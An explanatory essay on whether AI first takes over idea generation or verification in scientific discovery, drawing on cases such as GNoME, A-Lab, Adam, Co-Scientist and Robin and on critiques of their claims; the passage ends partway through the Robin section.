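# Which stage of scientific discovery AI takes over first: ideation or verification

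## The stages of discovery and what it means for AI to take one over

Scientific discovery means finding out something new about the world and establishing that it is true. For most of the history of science, people did all of this themselves, using instruments to measure and, later, computers to calculate. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work that used to need a scientist. Software proposes molecules and proofs, robots weigh and heat chemicals, and language models (programs that produce text and code) write and run the software for experiments.

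The order in which AI takes over the stages of discovery matters because people can still catch errors or change direction in the stages left to them. If AI thinks up the compounds but a chemist still judges the test results, the chemist can stop a false claim. If the chemist sets the goal and machines do both the testing and the judging, the chemist can steer the research but has little chance of noticing a wrong result.

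### Four stages, followed through one search

Suppose a team wants to build a better battery. Most lithium batteries carry charge through a flammable liquid, and the team must decide whether to spend the next two years looking for a solid replacement or working on something else, such as a cheaper electrode. Deciding which question is worth working on is called problem choice. If the team chooses the solid, a person or program must then name compounds through which lithium ions might move quickly. Proposing a possible answer to a chosen question is called candidate generation.

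The next stage is execution, the work that a test requires. The team grinds powders together, heats them in a furnace, presses the product into a pellet, and records its X-ray pattern and conductivity. Verification is judging whether the result is correct. Here, that means checking whether the X-ray pattern shows the intended compound or a mixture of known ones, whether lithium ions or moisture in the pellet carried the current, and whether another laboratory would measure the same conductivity.

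Real projects return to earlier stages, as when a pellet fails and the team goes back to its list of compounds, or sometimes to the question. In a closed loop, test results feed into the next proposal without a person in between. In an autonomous lab, robots run experiments that software has wholly or partly chosen.

People often reduce the stages of discovery to "ideation" and "verification", but each covers several tasks. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, includes generating proposals, assessing their feasibility, ranking them and comparing them in its hypothesis stage. A program that lists ten thousand possible battery compounds has only generated proposals. Judging which compounds would break down in damp air takes a different skill, and asking whether the battery needed a new solid at all is even further from generating a list. José Penadés, a microbiologist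 at Imperial College London who had tried a hypothesis-generating system from Google, said in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) that asking a question is "the most valuable thing", but he did not know whether a machine could ask a very good one.

An experiment from late 2026 separates two of these jobs, proposing equations and choosing what to measure. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, 12 rounds to find an unknown equation. In each round the model could propose up to three equations and had to pick two new points to measure. The true curve was smooth apart from a narrow peak, which covered 7% of the range of one input, and the starting data missed it. Picking points at random would have hit the peak region in 82% of trials. Sonnet 5.5 hit it in 19 of 32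 trials (59%) and GPT-6.1-Sol in one. GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring where its leading equations disagreed most, but they were all smooth curves that barely differed in the gap in the data where the peak lay.

The models were much better at fitting. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 measured three or more points inside the peak ten times and recovered the full equation each time. So the models could find the answer once they had the right data, but they did worse than chance at deciding where to measure, which is problem choice on a small scale. The task was artificial, with three inputs and no code or calculator allowed, and this weakness may be easy to fix. Always measuring the middle of the widest gap reached the peak region in all 32 trials, although this rule required knowing which input carried the peak.

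Verification also divides into separate tasks. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, separates checking the process from checking the outcome, and checking correctness from checking scientific contribution. For example, a conductivity figure for the new solid can be accurate but of no use because a compound already on the market performs better.

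It also matters who or what judges the answer. An external check is a test whose result does not depend on the opinion of the system that proposed the answer. Examples include measurements and proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Agreement among several AI models is not an external check, as Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *The Socratic PAUSE*, an essay on scientific judgement. They add that even Lean confirms only that a conclusion follows from the formal statement. Mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement matches the problem they had in mind.

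### Discovery and justification

Philosophers drew a similar line long before AI. In 1840, William Whewell divided discovery into a "happy thought", the development of that thought and its testing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. The now-standard terms, "context of discovery" and "context of justification", come from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), which distinguished how a thinker finds a theorem from how the same thinker presents it to the public. The idea is much older, as Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, but Reichenbach's wording helped make it canonical.

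Karl Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, held that there is no logical method of having new ideas and that only the testing of a theory is open to logical analysis. He described four ways to test a theory: checking whether its conclusions are consistent with one another, determining whether it makes an empirical claim or is true by definition, comparing it with other theories to see whether it would be an advance if it survived, and testing its predictions by experiment. Verification in this account includes several tasks, and the third concerns a theory's worth more than its truth.

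Reichenbach's "discovery" is close to candidate generation and his "justification" is close to verification, but neither covers much of problem choice or the furnace work. Philosophers also do not usually read the distinction between discovery and justification as a sequence in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes conceiving and validating as two approaches to a theory, one that develops its potential and one that assesses its worth.

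BACON, a program from around 1980, searched tables of numbers for constant ratios and simple relations, and reproduced Kepler's third law of planetary motion that way. Such programs already made it doubtful that machines would learn to test ideas long before they learned to propose them, as one might expect if Popper was right about ideas. But BACON needed people to supply the data, and it designed no experiments.

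### Three meanings of "take over"

The claim that AI has taken over a stage can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Taking over a stage can mean that AI does most of the work in it. The evidence for this is the share of candidate compounds or code that came from software, and the number of hours staff still spend. These figures are easy to collect, but they are also easy to read too much into. A program can supply nearly all the candidates without supplying any of the good ones. Even if AI does a large share of one stage, the whole project may not speed up if another stage is the bottleneck, the one currently limiting the pace of the whole process.

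Taking over a stage can also mean that AI does the work without human correction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines autonomy as the system, rather than a person, selecting the next action within a stage. To show this autonomy, researchers would have to publish a record of who chose each step, who threw out which results and how often somebody stepped in. Without that record, correction can be invisible. For example, if a team runs an agent (a language model that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps toward a goal by itself) fifty times and reports the best run, the team has corrected it by selection, even though nobody intervened in that run.

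Few teams publish such a record. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems, most of them built on language models. They found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the systems counted as closed loops. Seven of those only re-ran their steps mechanically, one was supported only by its developers' claim, and the one with external validation predated language-model agents. The two people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy than about which files were public, so the count of closed loops is less certain than the figures for public code and logs.

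Taking over a stage can also mean that AI does the work better or more cheaply than people. Showing this requires giving both the same task, using an external check or judges who don't know which side produced what, and counting all the costs. Published comparisons often use a different standard. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on how AI models work inside, tests the stages separately. It measures execution by having the system reproduce 16 existing papers, and has the system's hypotheses graded for novelty, impact and testability. But it compares the system with two other AI systems, not with human researchers.

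*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of robot-run laboratories, reports a system that optimised an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of settings. A competent biochemist would not try every combination either, so the 7% figure does not show how the system compares with a person. Cang's trials used random search as the baseline, so they do not show how a human scientist would have done, and people also tend to keep testing familiar ground.

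AI often takes over a stage under one of the three meanings but not another. In the battery search, software might write the entire list of compounds while a chemist strikes out most of it, so AI does most of the generating but still needs correction. A robot might run the furnace unattended for a month and still cost more per sample than a technician.

### Adam, a machine that ran the whole cycle

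The robot scientist Adam went through the full cycle well before the current systems existed. Ross King, a computer scientist then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, led the group that built Adam and reported its results in 2009. Adam studied orphan enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists knew these enzymes must exist because the reactions they drive take place in yeast, but did not know which genes encode them.

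Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain how Adam formed hypotheses. Its software searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for enzymes with no known gene. For each one, it looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match gave Adam the hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes that enzyme.

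The software then used the model to derive a prediction that a robot could test. If the gene encodes the enzyme, adding certain nutrients should affect a yeast strain that lacks the gene differently from ordinary yeast. Robot arms grew both strains with and without the nutrients. Adam could set up up to 1,000 experiments a day, and each typically ran for four days while instruments measured the cloudiness of each culture to estimate its growth. The software fitted curves to the readings, extracted growth rates and delays, and used statistics to decide whether the results supported the hypothesis.

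Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes this way, and its experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. King's team then tested three of the conclusions by hand, and all three held. The team also searched the literature and found published evidence for six of the gene assignments. Adam's software had treated those six enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete, so the error was in the choice of problem, not in the testing.

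Another of the 20 shows how an external check can support a wrong answer. Adam's software had proposed that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and the results of growth tests with 11 nutrients were consistent with this. But the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. The model could not represent that kind of regulation, so the software did not generate this explanation. The growth measurements were accurate, but it took people with wider knowledge to see that they were not enough to identify the gene's function.

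Adam did most of the work in candidate generation, execution and the statistical part of verification. It also worked without correction within the cycle. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes a loop with no human intervention beyond maintaining the equipment and restocking supplies. The same review explains that the method chose experiments to keep the total cost low, but that compares the machine's options with one another, not with the cost of a biologist doing the work.

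People made almost all the decisions about which problem to study. King's group chose yeast and orphan enzymes. According to the University of Cambridge news item *Rusty C3PO*, two Cambridge biologists helped construct the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Adam ran every stage, but only within a framework that people had set up. Similarly, King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines can now automate the individual components of science, that the hard part is integrating them, and that people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

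### Two simple answers

One view is that AI will take over ideation first, because a language model can write hypotheses much faster than experiments can test them. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) describe an influx of machine-made hypotheses that strains slow, manual checking and makes verification the bottleneck. Celik and Al-Hashimi likewise argue that AI has sped up discovery far more than justification.

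Quanta Magazine reports that in 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn gave a difficult design problem in quantum optics to a program called Melvin, which found a design overnight, but the experiment took four more years to succeed. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a larger 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with one of the study's leaders, describes a gap between what researchers can predict and what they can validate.

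The argument is weakest where candidates are very easy to check. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, a computer can often verify a candidate as soon as another program has generated it, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

The other answer is "testing first", because well-specified work is easier to automate than judgement. Once people have fixed the goal and the measure of success, software can try something, score it and try again until the budget runs out. Programs that tune machine-learning models did this years before there were conversational language models, and Ding and colleagues point out that such programs had automatic success criteria from the start. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) updates the argument: AI can write analysis code almost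 instantly and can set up numerical experiments as it goes. The paper concedes that physical experiments may remain the slow step, which limits "testing first" to tests that run inside a computer or in laboratories with enough robots. Cang's trials also lean towards "testing first", since the models were better at working out an answer from the data than at choosing which data to collect.

The two answers are partly about different jobs. "Ideas first" is a claim about generating candidates, and its defenders could grant that people still pick the problems. "Testing first" is a claim about execution, and about verification where an external check exists. The two sides disagree about whether AI's proposals are any good. "Ideas first" is in doubt if the compounds, drugs and research plans that AI proposes succeed no more often than the ones people would have tried anyway, because AI would then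 only have added to the backlog of laboratory tests. "Testing first" is in doubt if the routine work keeps needing a person to fix it, or if AI turns out to choose problems that experts would have been glad to choose themselves.

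## Materials: predicted crystals and the robots that make them

The largest numbers supporting the "ideas first" view come from materials science. On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind published a list of 381,000 new crystals that it had calculated to be stable, compared with about 48,000 from all earlier work. On the same day, a team in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made dozens of predicted compounds in 17 days. Chemists soon objected that many of the crystals were not new and that the Berkeley team's software had misread the measurements.

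### How GNoME proposes and filters crystals

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) has about 200,000 entries for inorganic crystals that researchers have reported. Earlier computer searches for new crystals mostly took a known crystal and swapped an element for a similar one.

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, widened this search with a system called GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration). One of its methods replaces some of the atoms in known crystals with other elements, under looser rules on which swaps to allow, and produced more than a billion candidates. The other starts from a chemical formula alone. The usual rules for balancing electric charge would exclude some real compounds, such as Li₁₅Si₄, so the team relaxed them. For each promising formula,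 a program then tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

Both methods use neural networks to filter candidate crystals, not to invent them. A graph network represents each atom in a crystal as a point, links neighbouring atoms, and passes information along the links to predict the crystal's total energy. The team checks the candidates with low enough predicted energies using density functional theory (DFT), a standard way of calculating energies from quantum physics that is far slower than the network. The team then adds the DFT results to the training data for the next round.

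After six rounds, more than 80% of the crystals that the network selected based on their structure passed the DFT check, up from less than 6% at the start. When the network had only the formula, the rate was 33%, compared with 1% in earlier work. So the main advance in GNoME was in judging candidates. The team could generate them more freely because the filter was accurate and took little compute.

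### What "stable" means

In this work, a compound is stable if it cannot lower its energy by splitting into other substances made of the same elements. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB, with an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom on a scale where the pure elements are at zero. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture, half of them in pure A and half in AB, averaging −0.20 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.25 eV per atom, it is stable. If it has an energy of −0.15, it would release energy by breaking up into A and AB.

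On a graph of energy against composition, the stable compounds and the straight lines between them form a boundary called the convex hull. The height of any other compound above the hull is the energy it would release by decomposing.

The hull moves whenever someone finds a compound with a lower energy, so GNoME has two headline figures. Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the crystals in earlier databases. Many of these competed with one another, and only 381,000 were on the hull once the team had added them all. The new crystals also pushed at least 5,000 older ones off it.

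GNoME started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and 736 of its stable structures matched crystals that other researchers had since made independently. This is good evidence that the method can find real crystals. The matches make up about 0.2% of GNoME's list of stable structures, but this is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others and failed attempts do not usually get into the databases.

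### Whether the crystals were new or useful

DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), presented 380,000 stable materials "that could power future technologies". The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined part of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

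Some of their objections take little chemistry to understand. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up about 11% of the list.

The more serious objection concerns disorder. In many real solids, two similar elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. Terbium and samarium ions, for example, have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix in a hot furnace. A DFT calculation on a small piece of crystal at absolute zero must assign each atom its own position, and it ignores the effect of heat, which favours mixing. GNoME therefore lists TbSmSeO₂ as a distinct crystal, with the two metals in separate positions. Cheetham and Seshadri expect that trying to make it would produce a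 disordered solid with a well-known structure.

Ordering atoms in this way lowers a crystal's symmetry, so it should change the mix of symmetry types across the whole list, and it does. The two most common symmetry types in the ICSD account for about 16% of its structures but only about 2% of GNoME's. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten GNoME entries at random and found a known structure type for every one. Ten is a tiny sample, and a new combination of elements in a familiar structure can still be a new compound. The two chemists expected the list to contain some striking compounds but had not yet found one, and they judged its overall compositions credible.

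Their objection about usefulness applies to the 528 promising lithium conductors that Merchant and colleagues had picked out. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that these compounds contain the kind of negative ions that let lithium move easily but usually break down at a battery's voltages. The filter had selected for energy and conductivity, but a working battery also needs materials that withstand its voltages. According to Silicon Republic, DeepMind told The Register that it stood by "all claims" in the paper.

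Later estimates of how much of GNoME's list is disordered vary widely. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) compared a sample of GNoME's structures with known disordered crystals and found a disordered parent for only 0.73% of them. It treats that figure as a lower bound, because the parent crystal is often missing from the databases. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) looked for pairs of metals similar enough in size to mix, and found at least one pair in 39,067 of a group of 45,195 GNoME structures, or 86%. That figure is closer to an upper bound, because metals of similar size do not always mix.

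Microsoft's MatterGen uses a neural network to generate crystals, and users can ask for a particular property. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, its developers set four target values for the bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists being squeezed, and generated 8,192 candidates for each. Automatic filters for novelty and stability reduced these to 75, and experts chose four to make. One attempt worked, producing TaCr₂O₆, and the team reported that its measured bulk modulus was close to the target.

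MatterGen had predicted an ordered crystal, but the tantalum and chromium atoms in the product were disordered. According to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), researchers later argued from a crystallographic analysis that the product belongs to a known family of disordered solids. If so, the compound met the model's design target but was already known to chemists.

### A-Lab: from recipe to furnace

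Predicted crystals are only proposals until somebody makes them. Basita Das, a materials scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) that a chemist might produce one or two materials in five years. A-Lab, an autonomous lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was meant to speed this up. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports A-Lab's first results.

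People chose the targets. The team started with compounds that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, listed as theoretical and as stable or nearly stable. It excluded those that contained toxic, radioactive or very rare elements or would react with air. From the remaining 146, it chose 57 whose ingredients it could readily get.

For each target, the lab's software proposed up to five recipes. One model, trained on 33,343 published procedures, found known compounds similar to the target and chose the ingredients used to make them, much as a chemist would. A second model suggested the furnace temperature. Robots then weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dried the mixture and heated it for four hours. A robot arm moved the cooled product to a station that ground it and measured its X-ray pattern.

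If a recipe's yield was below 50%, a second program looked for a better recipe. It recorded which pairs of substances reacted in the furnace, and avoided routes whose intermediates would release little energy in turning into the desired compound. For example, one route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ stalled because it passed through two compounds that would release only 0.008 eV per atom in forming the target. The program found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which would release 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

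This program improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had produced nothing before. But 30 of the 36 compounds that the team now counts as successes came from the recipes based on the literature. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked. These targets were all on or close to the hull, and among them a compound's calculated stability was not clearly linked to whether the lab made it.

The lab still needed a chemist to fix some of its failures. Eleven of the 17 targets it did not make involved slow reactions. Researchers obtained two more of the compounds by regrinding the failed samples by hand and heating them to a higher temperature, which are routine steps that the lab's program could not choose.

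### Reading the X-ray pattern

A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on which elements it contains and where their atoms sit. A powder with several compounds in it produces overlapping patterns, and someone has to work out which compounds are there.

A-Lab did this with two programs. The first used a neural network, which the team trained for each target on simulated patterns of known compounds that shared the target's elements and on a pattern calculated for the target itself. It identified the compounds present by a vote among a hundred versions of the network. The second did Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one.

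On this basis, the team originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days of publication. He told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level".

Palgrave and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 36 products that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help, and found errors in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases the model fitted the data very badly, often missing strong peaks. In 24 cases the A-Lab team had claimed an ordered crystal without evidence of order, although chemists already knew of a disordered version. Three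 compounds were already in the ICSD. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

A-Lab reported five compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal, such as tin. Chemists had described disordered versions of them in the 1980s. The tin compound's predicted X-ray pattern is almost identical to that of the known disordered version, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. Even a perfect reading of the pattern could not have shown that the robots had made the new, ordered version.

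Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. Ceder, who leads A-Lab, posted a reply with additional data in December 2023. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous lab could achieve.

*Nature* published a correction two years later. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the new analysis. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four as inconclusive, leaving 36 successes out of 57, or 63%. They also explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

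The correction and the critique conflict less than they appear to. The team counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so A-Lab can succeed by making a compound that chemists already knew. The robots seem to have made roughly what the team asked for in most of the cases it counts, but the claim that these were discoveries failed.

A-Lab's weak point was interpreting its measurements, particularly judging whether a material was new. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also test whether known materials explain the data. A-Lab's programs focused on whether the target fitted the data. The team had given them no earlier experimental reports on the targets, although chemists had published the same or closely related compositions for many of them. As with Adam's yeast gene, the system had not considered the correct alternative explanation.

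### Autonomous laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Software has since become better at reading X-ray patterns. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that generates several possible explanations of a pattern and tests each by refinement, which is close to what the critics wanted. In its developers' tests, it matched a human expert at identifying the compounds in a sample. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group has also published a new system that sends ambiguous results to a human expert. Better software avoids some of the errors in the 2023 paper, but it cannot tell tin from antimony when the two look nearly the same in X-ray data, and it can only compare a sample with compounds already in a database.

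*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how A-Lab now works. An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next round of experiments, and the lab completes these rounds roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That figure doesn't measure how many of the results are correct or worth having. People maintain and improve the machines, set the direction of the research and decide what to test next.

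People also still do much of the physical work. In the original experiments they loaded the bottles, vials and crucibles before each campaign, refilled the powders and cleaned the sample holders. Machines failed or needed attention in about 3.9% of operations over a year and a half. Sisson reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely, using the lab's cameras. According to the abstract of *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), on the website of the equipment maker Chemspeed, robots in most such labs cannot detect and correct their own errors as they happen. LIRA adds cameras and a model that interprets their images so that the robots can adjust.

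Autonomous labs do best when people have already agreed on a number to improve. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review, describes a German-led series of labs that make solar cells. One can produce and test an estimated 216 devices per working day. Another varied ten manufacturing settings for cells made from perovskites, a family of light-absorbing crystals, and reached efficiencies above 23%. A solar cell's efficiency is easy to measure and doesn't depend on whether the material is new, so these results are less open to dispute than A-Lab's. The same review still gives A-Lab's result as 41 new compounds out of 58. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a similar search, in which a lab works through hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions to find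 faster and more selective catalysts.

Projects that aim for new crystals still produce few. Dairaghi describes one from 2024, led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute, in which AI screening cost $2.50 per compound identified, not counting the computers. The team chose six candidates to make and reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. A year later, a group led from Singapore found two more of the same general type. AI had made it very cheap to list candidates, but not to make and confirm each crystal.

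There is some evidence that AI can choose recipes better than chemists. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a model on failed, unpublished attempts to make certain crystals. The model predicted the conditions for making new vanadium selenites better than experienced chemists did. Journals seldom publish failures, so a model trained only on the literature lacks this information. A lab that records all its failed recipes could supply it.

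People still choose the problem. In Bisht and colleagues' example of the solid battery material, scientists must decide whether conductivity, stability against the electrodes or ease of manufacture is limiting the battery before asking MatterGen for a particular property. The researchers also point out that a failed or surprising synthesis must be interpreted before it counts as evidence, and that a single attempt can take months.

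### The withdrawn MIT study

None of these cases measures how an AI tool changes the working day of materials scientists. A November 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, claimed to do that. According to a summary on Slashdot, it covered 1,018 scientists at an American company. The tool had supposedly automated 57% of their "idea-generation tasks" and left the best scientists to focus on judging its suggestions. The paper reported that the scientists discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, but 82% of them were less satisfied with their work.

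If the paper's claim that scientists moved from proposing candidates to judging them had been true, it would have been the most direct evidence that AI takes over ideation first. The paper became widely known before any journal had accepted it. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that, after a confidential review, it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public preprint server and said that its author was no longer at the university. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The paper is therefore not evidence for any of its claims, including the one about scientists' changing role.

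Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and co-authors that measured AI's effects on scientists using 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63%. This narrowing suggests that even when people still choose the problems, AI may steer them toward questions with plenty of data. But publication records don't include how scientists divide their time, and the scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with. Testing the claim in the MIT paper would require records of how long the same scientists spent proposing and judging candidates before and after they got the tool, and a comparison group without it.

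## Biomedical hypotheses proposed by AI and tested at the bench

Calculations could at least estimate whether the crystals proposed by GNoME and MatterGen were stable. In biomedicine, language models read the literature and write hypotheses in prose, and testing these usually requires living cells, which take time to grow. Since 2025, several teams have tested such hypotheses in the laboratory. Most of these tests were small, and in two of the best-known cases human researchers already had the answer.

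### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on the company's Gemini language model. A scientist writes the research goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that could treat liver scarring, and a supervising agent divides the work among the others.

Co-Scientist's generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, some of them by simulating a debate between experts. A reflection agent criticises each one. In one kind of review, it checks whether the hypothesis, if true, would explain known experimental findings better than existing explanations do. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), it summarises the findings that fit and adds them to the hypothesis.

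A ranking agent then runs a tournament using Elo ratings, as in chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. The agent compares two hypotheses and picks a winner, whose rating rises while the loser's falls. The ratings change more when the result is less expected. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A newcomer has a 50% chance against another newcomer but only a 9% chance against a hypothesis rated 1600, so beating the latter earns it almost twice as many points. For the top-ranked hypotheses, the agent simulates a debate of several turns before it decides. A separate agent groups similar hypotheses to help organise the matches and keep the selection varied.

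An evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending them. Each rewrite is a new entry in the tournament, so a bad one can't displace a good original. Another agent collects the faults that recur in the reviews and passes them on for the next round. Scientists can add their own reviews at any point.

The whole process relies on language models' judgments, so a high rating is not an external check. Google's team found that higher-rated answers to hard multiple-choice science questions were more often correct, which is mildly reassuring, but those questions already had known answers.

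### Liver fibrosis: two out of three against none out of two

Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, wanted to find existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) compares his choices with those of Co-Scientist, an AI system. Peltz picked two candidates based on his own literature review and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's picks helped. Two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted the regeneration of liver cells.

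The result is an external check because the model's predictions could not affect how the cells responded. But the test covered only five drugs. If the picks were equally good and two of the five happened to work, there would be a 3 in 10 chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three, so luck alone could easily produce this result. The comparison also involved only one expert and one disease.

New Scientist reported in 2025 that Steven O'Reilly, of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics, saw nothing new in the system's drug picks, which included the approved cancer drug vorinostat, because researchers already knew that such drugs act against fibrosis. If he is right, the system did well at finding and weighing published evidence. That is still useful for choosing what to test next, and the system chose better than Peltz, who had also read the literature.

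*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* also reports tests of repurposed drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how strongly researchers should word claims about AI, argues that positive results of this kind support the narrow claim that the system, under expert guidance, generated candidates that received support in laboratory tests. That claim does not cover whether the drugs would help patients.

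### The gene-transfer hypothesis

José Penadés, the Imperial College microbiologist who doubted whether a machine could ask a very good question, gave Co-Scientist a problem that his team had already solved. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that behave like incomplete viruses: they can build a viral shell but not the tail that a virus needs to enter a cell. Penadés asked Co-Scientist how the same stretches had spread through several species of bacteria.

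Penadés's team had spent most of a decade working out that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which species they can enter. The team had not yet published this when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was his team's. According to Google DeepMind, he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company confirmed that it did not.

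Part of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper by Penadés's team showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and New Scientist reported that the system had that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the tails came only from viruses infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to see that shells could also pick up tails outside the cell, from viruses that infect other species. Penadés replied that the pieces of the answer were all in print but scattered, and that the system had put them together.

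Both points can be true. Candidate generation often consists of joining published pieces, and his own team, which knew the 2023 paper better than anyone, needed experiments to get past its assumption about where the tails came from. The system may not have relied on that assumption. Either way, the match is one retrospective success on a question that an expert had already narrowed to something answerable. To estimate how often Co-Scientist is right, researchers would need to test it on many such questions whose results are unpublished and count the misses.

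The claim that an early hint would have saved years also needs qualification, because the team would have known which experiment to run first but would still have had to run it. Google DeepMind itself argues that agents have reduced the effort of generating ideas faster than the effort of validating them.

### Robin and a drug for dry macular degeneration

Unlike Co-Scientist, which only proposes hypotheses, Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also works with the experimental results. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes Robin as a combination of literature-search and data-analysis agents that generate hypotheses, suggest experiments, interpret the results and update the hypotheses.

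FutureHouse reported the main test of its AI system, Robin, in 2025. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. A layer of cells behind the retina normally engulfs debris that the light-sensing cells shed, and Robin's literature agents proposed that a drug that increased this activity might slow the disease. Robin then proposed drugs and a laboratory test, and people ran the test on cultured cells. A data-analysis agent called Finch processed the measurements, and Robin used them to choose a second set of drugs.

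The candidate from this loop was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It blocks a family of enzymes called Rho kinases. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to measure which genes the treated cells had switched on, and the analysis pointed to ABCA1, a pump that moves fats out of cells.

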